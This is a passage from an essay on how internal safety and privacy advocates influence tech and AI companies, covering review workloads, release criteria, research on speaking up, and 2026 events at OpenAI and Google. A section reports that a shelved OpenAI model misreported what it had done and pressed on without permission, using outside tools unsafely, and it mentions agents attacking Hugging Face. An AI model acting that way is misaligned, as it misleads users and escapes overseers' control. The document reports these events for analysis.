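Reviewers may also have too little time to do more than check boxes. Suppose each of the 50 product teams at Ruth's company releases something every month, and all 600 releases a year need a privacy review. Ruth and her four colleagues have about 1,100 working days a year, or less than two days per release. If they spend ten days on each of the 60 riskiest releases, they have 500 days left for the other 540. They would also have to choose the 60 from the teams' own descriptions, and the chat team might describe its feature without mentioning the stored copies. If a company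 makes reviews compulsory without hiring more reviewers, both the product teams and the reviewers will probably just check boxes.

The disagreement is partly about how precise a rule should be. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan's research on corporate privacy, which found that vague laws could give privacy professionals more power, because companies had to rely on their judgement about what the law required. Waldman, by contrast, found that companies use vagueness to define compliance as whatever suits them. Vagueness probably helps an advocate if her company already respects her judgement, but hurts her if the company is looking for an excuse to ignore it.

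Letting teams help write the rule can reduce the problem. Teams at a health care analytics company helped develop an ethics checklist that they had to complete before any model reached users. It required them to validate the training data, consult the people affected and write down foreseeable harms. The company built it into the automated process that tests and releases code. Its head of engineering told MIT Sloan Management Review, "It had to feel like something we do". This is one manager's account of the company's own program, but it fits Huising's finding that people comply more readily with safety staff who know their work.

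### When auditors' advice goes nowhere

Advice without a mandate often goes unused, though it is hard to tell how often. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) is the survey of algorithm auditors that Ali and colleagues cited. Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people and 189 organizations whose work involved or related to auditing algorithms, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

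Organizations may have followed most of the auditors' advice, even though 80% of auditors reported that some of their recommendations had not been carried out. Suppose each auditor made ten recommendations and organizations ignored 15% of all recommendations at random. The chance that an auditor had all ten carried out would be 0.85^10, or about 20%. The other 80% of auditors would have had at least one ignored, which matches the survey. Organizations could also have ignored most recommendations and produced the same result, if the remaining auditors happened to work for attentive clients. To compare mandates with persuasion, researchers would have to count how many recommendations organizations carried out and record which ones a rule had backed.

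### Writing a release criterion

Ruth's company required a completed form, and got one. A release criterion can require a result, but someone has to write it carefully.

Suppose Ruth persuades the company that no more than 1 in 10,000 summaries may quote a deleted message. The team tests 10,000 summaries and finds no failures. A feature that fails twice as often as the criterion allows would still pass this test about 14% of the time. If the team can run the test up to five times and report only its best result, the chance rises to about 52%. For 95% confidence that the feature meets the criterion, the team would need about 30,000 summaries without a failure, and every run on the same version would have to count. The test chats must also contain recently deleted messages, or the feature will pass because it had none to quote.

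The company also has to decide who can make exceptions. If the product manager can waive the criterion, it is only advice. If nobody can, it may block a launch for a trivial reason, and the company may then abolish it, as one company did with its accessibility team's power to block releases. Ruth might propose that only a director can waive it, in writing and with reasons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets criteria of this kind for dangerous capabilities. It states that the company will not deploy models that reach a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

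OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards before release. A researcher who wants those safeguards only has to show that the model crosses the threshold, which is easier than arguing from scratch that it is too dangerous. But people still have to judge when a risk is "sufficiently" small, and the group that advises on safeguards does not make the final decision. The rules are also changing. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the threshold.

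### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of poor results in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026) that OpenAI had planned to introduce the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

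Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded what OpenAI calls "scope authorization" by pressing on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

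The second fault was closely related to something users would want. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorized behaviour. In the studies of AI ethics staff, a valuable feature usually took priority over a safety concern when the two conflicted, but here the company postponed the whole release.

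It is less clear how this happened. Zeff and Beaumont both attribute the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the reasons publicly, but the decision is attributed only to the company. We therefore don't know who made it, whether anyone in the company opposed it, or whether the researchers had to persuade anyone. Jain's mention of a "bar" suggests a standard, but OpenAI could have set a numerical limit before the tests or made a judgement after seeing the results. The Safety Advisory Group may have been involved, but that is a guess, since the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, and Jain's reasons concerned how this one behaved.

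The timing also makes it hard to know how much the tests mattered on their own. Reports of misbehaving AI systems had been appearing all summer, parts of the industry were calling for slower development, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Leaders under that much scrutiny may accept test results that they would have disputed a year earlier. Still, the case is unusual in this field because the launch didn't go ahead and the company gave its safety test results as the reason.

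In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), a commentary for Transformer, Jasper Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and controlled the release. The researchers' concerns prevailed this time, but OpenAI sets its own standard for release and could lower it.

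## What does advocacy cost, and what happens when backing is lost?

Three days after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out, and the researchers disagree. Most internal safety advocates face less dramatic risks, usually a poor performance rating, a missed promotion or exhaustion.

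### How managers rate people who object

Management scholars use "voice" to mean raising a concern or proposal with people who could act on it, instead of staying silent or leaving. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends it. Ruth's report on the chat summaries is an example of challenging voice. A colleague who tells the launch meeting that the privacy form works well is using supportive voice.

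The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarizes a field study and two experiments by Burris. The field study collected data from store managers at 281 restaurants and from their supervisors. People who defended existing policies got better performance ratings, and people who challenged them more often got poor ones. In the first experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either defended or challenged existing policies. They considered the challenger less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to adopt that employee's idea. The second experiment put 51 teams of four undergraduates in charge of supplying a bookstore chain's new music department. Challengers again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

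The field study can't show on its own that objecting lowers a rating, because people who are doing badly may have more to object to. The first experiment deals with this by controlling what the employee said. But 45 people is a small sample, and nobody in either experiment had to keep working with the challenger.

Other research seems to contradict Burris. Burris et al. (2022) describe a long-running split between studies finding that supervisors reward people who speak up and studies finding that supervisors retaliate against them. Burris contributed to both sides. He and two colleagues wrote *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, which looked at performance ratings and dismissals. According to Florida International University's *Are You Speaking Up and Being Heard*, that study examined 335 restaurant general managers and found that employees who speak up generally get credit for it.

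The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Suppose a manager rates silent employees 3.0 out of 5, challengers 3.3 and supporters 3.8. Employees who speak up get higher ratings on average than those who stay silent, but challengers get lower ratings than supporters. On these invented numbers, reporting her defect would not lower Ruth's rating, though a colleague who praised the privacy form would be rated higher.

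Two newer studies suggest that challengers can avoid the penalty by also helping their leader. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes both. One surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks. The other was an experiment with 528 American adults that randomly varied how an imaginary employee spoke up and how much that employee helped the boss. In both studies, leaders saw challengers as a threat and gave them less power, unless the challenger also helped them a lot, for example with a heavy workload.

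This fits Huising's finding that laboratory researchers cooperated more with safety specialists who did menial work for them. Ruth could help the product manager prepare for the launch and then raise the deleted messages. Following this advice would add work for people who already have extra work, though. The measure was also how much power a leader would give the employee, not whether the leader would fix the problem.

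Being on good terms with a manager may not be enough to get concerns raised or accepted. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports a study of "prohibitive voice", which means pointing out a risk or objecting to how things are done. Employees who had strong relationships with their leaders did not raise such concerns more often, and their leaders were not more receptive, although the researchers had expected both. An employee who is close to a manager may have more to lose by bringing bad news. Much of the advice advocates give each other is about building relationships, so this result deserves more attention than it gets.

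### Whose objections cost more

The response also depends on who is speaking. In *Who Gets Credit for Input?* (2015), Howell, Harrison, Burris and Detert studied 693 employees in 89 units of credit unions. Among employees who reported speaking up the same amount, supervisors gave more credit to full-time staff, members of the ethnic majority and people at the centre of the unit's communication network. An advocate who works outside the product team starts at a disadvantage in that network, whatever her background.

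Gender also affects how much people gain from making constructive suggestions. In *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), McClean, Martin and colleagues studied cadets at a US military academy and then ran an experiment. Men who proposed improvements gained more standing in their team than women who did the same, and their teammates were more likely to see them as leaders. Pointing out problems, which is most of the job for safety staff, did not raise the standing of men or women.

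A third study comes closer to advocacy for a cause. Hekman and colleagues (2017) examined 350 executives and found that women and non-white executives who visibly valued diversity got lower ratings from their bosses than those who didn't. White men's ratings were no higher or lower when they did the same. In a follow-up experiment, working adults judged women and non-white managers less effective when those managers hired someone like themselves. People seem to suspect self-interest when the advocate belongs to the group that would benefit.

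None of these studies covered safety or AI ethics staff, but their findings are consistent with what several ethics workers told Ali and colleagues about the extra risk for marginalised groups. The findings also suggest that a company learns less than it thinks from who speaks up, because some employees have good reason to keep quiet about a defect that others would report.

### Burnout

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a result of chronic workplace stress that hasn't been successfully managed. Its signs are exhaustion, cynicism about the job and reduced effectiveness. In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that jobs cause the most strain when they combine high demands with little control. That combination gives advocates a reason to be prone to burnout. Ruth, for example, has to prevent privacy harm in 50 teams' products but can't require any of them to change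 their code.

In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), the journalist Melissa Heikkilä reported that Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, took medical leave because of stress. Practitioners described being pressured to fix large, systemic problems without proper support and often facing hostility online. Deng and colleagues conclude that practitioners still often lack the training and organizational support to do the work well.

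These accounts can't show that responsible AI staff burn out more often than engineers with the same deadlines. Someone would have to survey both groups with the same questions. Interviews could make burnout look more or less common than it is, because a reporter writing about burnout will look for people who have had it, while academic studies of practitioners at work will miss those who have already quit.

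When an advocate burns out, the organization loses their influence as well as their working hours. That influence depends on knowing which engineer a team listens to and which director once had a bad experience with a regulator, and little of this is written down. If Ruth takes three months of leave, a temporary replacement can review forms, but product managers will not return the replacement's calls as quickly.

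### When threatening to leave helps

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the best-known account of the choice facing an unhappy advocate. When a firm or organization gets worse, its customers and members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaving is simple, but managers have to guess the reason for it. Complaining lets them know the reason, but it takes effort and may achieve nothing.

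Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, people will go without complaining first, and those who care most about quality are often the earliest to go, so the organization loses its best critics. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, can prevent this by keeping critics inside long enough to argue. It also makes their threats to leave more serious, because a person with no attachment would already have left.

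Hirschman saw a danger in too much loyalty. During the Vietnam War, some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration opposed the policy but stayed in their posts. Colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount. Hirschman argued that by accepting this role, they gave up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. An AI ethicist whom colleagues always introduce as "our conscience" may be in the same position.

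A rough calculation shows when such a threat might work. Suppose that replacing Ruth would cost her company $400,000 in recruitment, training and delayed work. The cheap fix, switching off summaries in chats with deleted messages, costs $200,000. If her resignation were the only consideration, the product manager should agree to this fix only if Ruth is more than 50% likely to leave without it. Few managers would believe that someone was that likely to resign over one defect. Delaying the launch costs $2 million, so even a certain resignation would not justify it. Matching that cost would take five certain resignations, or ten people who each had an even chance of leaving.

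Threats therefore work best for people whose departure would badly hurt the organization, and for groups. The clearest case in the AI industry came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within days. Everyone could see that the employees had somewhere to go and that the company would be nearly worthless without them. Investors and others also pressed for his return, so the letter may not have been decisive. It also wasn't a campaign for safety, and some signatories probably wanted to protect the value of their shares.

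Individual advocates rarely have this much leverage. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a researcher there, describes trying to stop Google from making an AI deal with the Pentagon. He had first raised Google's role in the supply chain for immigration enforcement. In February 2026 he wrote to Jeff Dean, then chief scientist, who had spoken out publicly, to ask how he could help. Dean suggested emailing three of the company's most senior executives. Turner did, and later had lunch with Dean and proposed his own framework. By his account, senior management insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, nobody evaluated the framework, and Google then quietly signed the deal. He also reports that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, insisted its AI principles had not changed.

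Turner wondered why Dean, with so much leverage, had not kept Google out of the immigration contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he acknowledged that a chief scientist can't constantly get his way by threatening to quit. Each threat uses up some goodwill, and failing to carry one out makes the next less believable.

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over the April deal. Their resignations came too late to prevent the deal. They may make Google more careful about the next contract, but they also removed people who would have argued against it. In August, Dean left his role to found a startup, so an employee who had spent months winning his support would have needed another ally.

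### When a team loses its place

An advocate can also lose her position in a reorganization, even if she hasn't resigned or had a bad review. Three large companies have reorganized well-known safety or responsibility teams, each in a different way.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported. The team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff, who worked with product teams and outside experts to anticipate harm from new features. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, although it did not guarantee them jobs.

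OpenAI reorganized its safety teams in July 2026, as its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving after two years. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

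The Financial Times then reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides accept that OpenAI gave these subjects to senior staff in existing teams. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The dispute is therefore largely about whether specialists in different teams still count as one team if they share a boss. Nobody appears to have lost a job. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture.

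In late August 2026, Google announced internally that it was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, which builds its models, and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account, based on the internal email. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also report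 worries that the team would find it harder to spot threats in new models.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across its models and products. In 2024, by contrast, Google's *Building for our AI future* said it was moving responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2026 move gave up some of that closeness. Google may have decided that coordination between responsibility teams mattered more, or that a team near the top of global affairs would get more attention from executives. But staff who test for biological risks need early access to models more than they need to work closely with lobbyists.

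### Closer to decisions, or easier to ignore?

People who defend this kind of change say specialists do more good inside the teams that make decisions, and most of what advocates report supports that view. Ethics staff had their best experiences when they joined a project early, and privacy champions preferred to raise problems before anyone wrote code.

Suppose Ruth's company breaks up the privacy team and assigns her to the chat team. She would attend the design meetings, where she would probably have learned about the stored copies in time to prevent the defect. But the product manager would now write her performance review instead of the head of privacy, who rated her well for finding problems. If Burris is right about how managers see challengers, the product manager may count her objections against her. The company could avoid this risk and keep most of the benefit by letting her sit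 with the chat team while the head of privacy still decides her pay and promotion.

When a team is broken up, its members also lose the meetings where they can talk among themselves. At Advent, the hospital where Kellogg saw reform succeed, the reformers worked out new routines in meetings that defenders of the old system did not attend. In a privacy team's meetings, Ruth can ask whether a defect is serious enough to fight over and hear that another team has the same stored copies. If five specialists were spread across five product teams, someone would have to schedule that conversation, and they would cancel it first in a busy week.

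Google's staff, by contrast, keep their colleagues but move away from the people who build the models. In *Companies That Quiet Employee Opinions Alienate Workers* (University of Texas at Austin, 2009), Burris explains that a manager who is central in a unit's communication network has a good chance of hearing about problems, while one at the edge depends on others to pass on the news. The same is probably true of a safety team, which can have a formal right to test every model and still miss a casual remark from which it would have learned what to test for.

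OpenAI offers a partial test of whether placing safety under research silences the safety staff. Two months after making that change, the company shelved a finished model because of alignment tests, and Jain explained the reasons in public. In September, OpenAI also announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so work on catastrophic risk had clearly not stopped. Both events suggest that the safety staff had not been silenced. However, OpenAI's models had attacked another company in July, and journalists and politicians were watching closely. The merged structure might not hold up in a year with less scrutiny.

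After a reorganization puts specialists inside product teams, a company may delay fewer launches either because the specialists prevent problems early or because they have stopped objecting, so counting delays generally wouldn't show which happened. Outside testers would have to look for defects in products released before and after the reorganization, as in the proposed test of champions, and compare the results with those from a similar company that had not reorganized. No one has reported that Meta, OpenAI or Google arranged such a test.

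### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal's first report, on 1 October, said the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to work as openly as before.

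OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the most detail on the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies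 on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, which policy that broke, or whether anyone had approved it. It may have good reasons, since the details could reveal the information it wanted to protect. But without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the violation was serious or whether the company has treated similar cases the same way.

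The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because a company can enforce a real policy more strictly when the person who broke it has annoyed management. OpenAI's statement is mostly about whether the researchers broke a rule, and Balesni's claim is about why the company dismissed them, so proving one would not settle the other. Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell in February 2021 left a similar uncertainty. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving files out of the company, while her supporters thought it was punishing her for criticism.

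The law may offer little protection in such a case. California's SB 53 protects reports to the authorities or to a superior, but it doesn't clearly cover a conversation with an outside evaluator, even one the company invited in. Nobody has established whether the law applies to these three people.

The effect on colleagues is also unproven. The researchers are well placed to hear from former teammates, but they have an interest in the answer, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. Fear would be understandable even if OpenAI is entirely right. An employee who can't see the evidence knows only that three people who worked on safety, at least one of whom dealt with METR, have lost their jobs. The cautious response is to tell METR less. Without discussing the case, OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating exactly what its staff may tell an evaluator and who can approve further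 disclosures.

In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers can't take much credit for this, because OpenAI had made the promise before they wrote the letter, which at most made the promise more embarrassing to break.

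### A letter from 1,100 employees

Speaking as a group reduces some of these risks. A manager can give one challenger a poor rating, but doing that to hundreds of people at once is much harder. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

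The letter's signatories went over their own employers' heads. This makes sense if a company that slows down alone will fall behind. Even a chief executive who fully agreed with the letter could answer that competitors would not wait, whereas a government can at least try to make all the companies slow down together.

Several leaders of AI companies moved closer to the letter's position over the following months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he then proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general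 pause.

The signatories addressed their letter to the government, but it has been less receptive than people they had not asked. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Trump set up an AI task force in October, but told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (Bloomberg, November 2026).

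The letter may not have caused the executives' change of tone. The title of Amodei's essay echoes the letter's, which suggests that he had noticed the letter, or at least that the phrase had spread. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the same month, which could have prompted both the letter and the executives' statements. Some executives also held similar views already. Musk, for example, had signed a public call for a six-month pause in 2023. And if Sacks is right, Amodei had a commercial reason to want rules whether or not any employee asked for them.

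Suppose there was a 40% chance that leading executives would call for a slowdown by the end of September without the letter, and a 50% chance with it. The letter would then have been a real success, raising the chance by a quarter. But in four out of five cases where such a call followed such a letter, the executives would have spoken up anyway. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the sequence of events looks the same whatever they are.

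Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Minutes might show that in early July an executive planned to oppose any slowdown, then changed position after seeing how many senior researchers had signed. Another test is whether companies where a larger share of staff signed moved further, though those companies may have hired more worried people in the first place. If employers took the letter as a sign of who might resign, that would be Hirschman's mechanism, and an executive might well prefer not to admit it.
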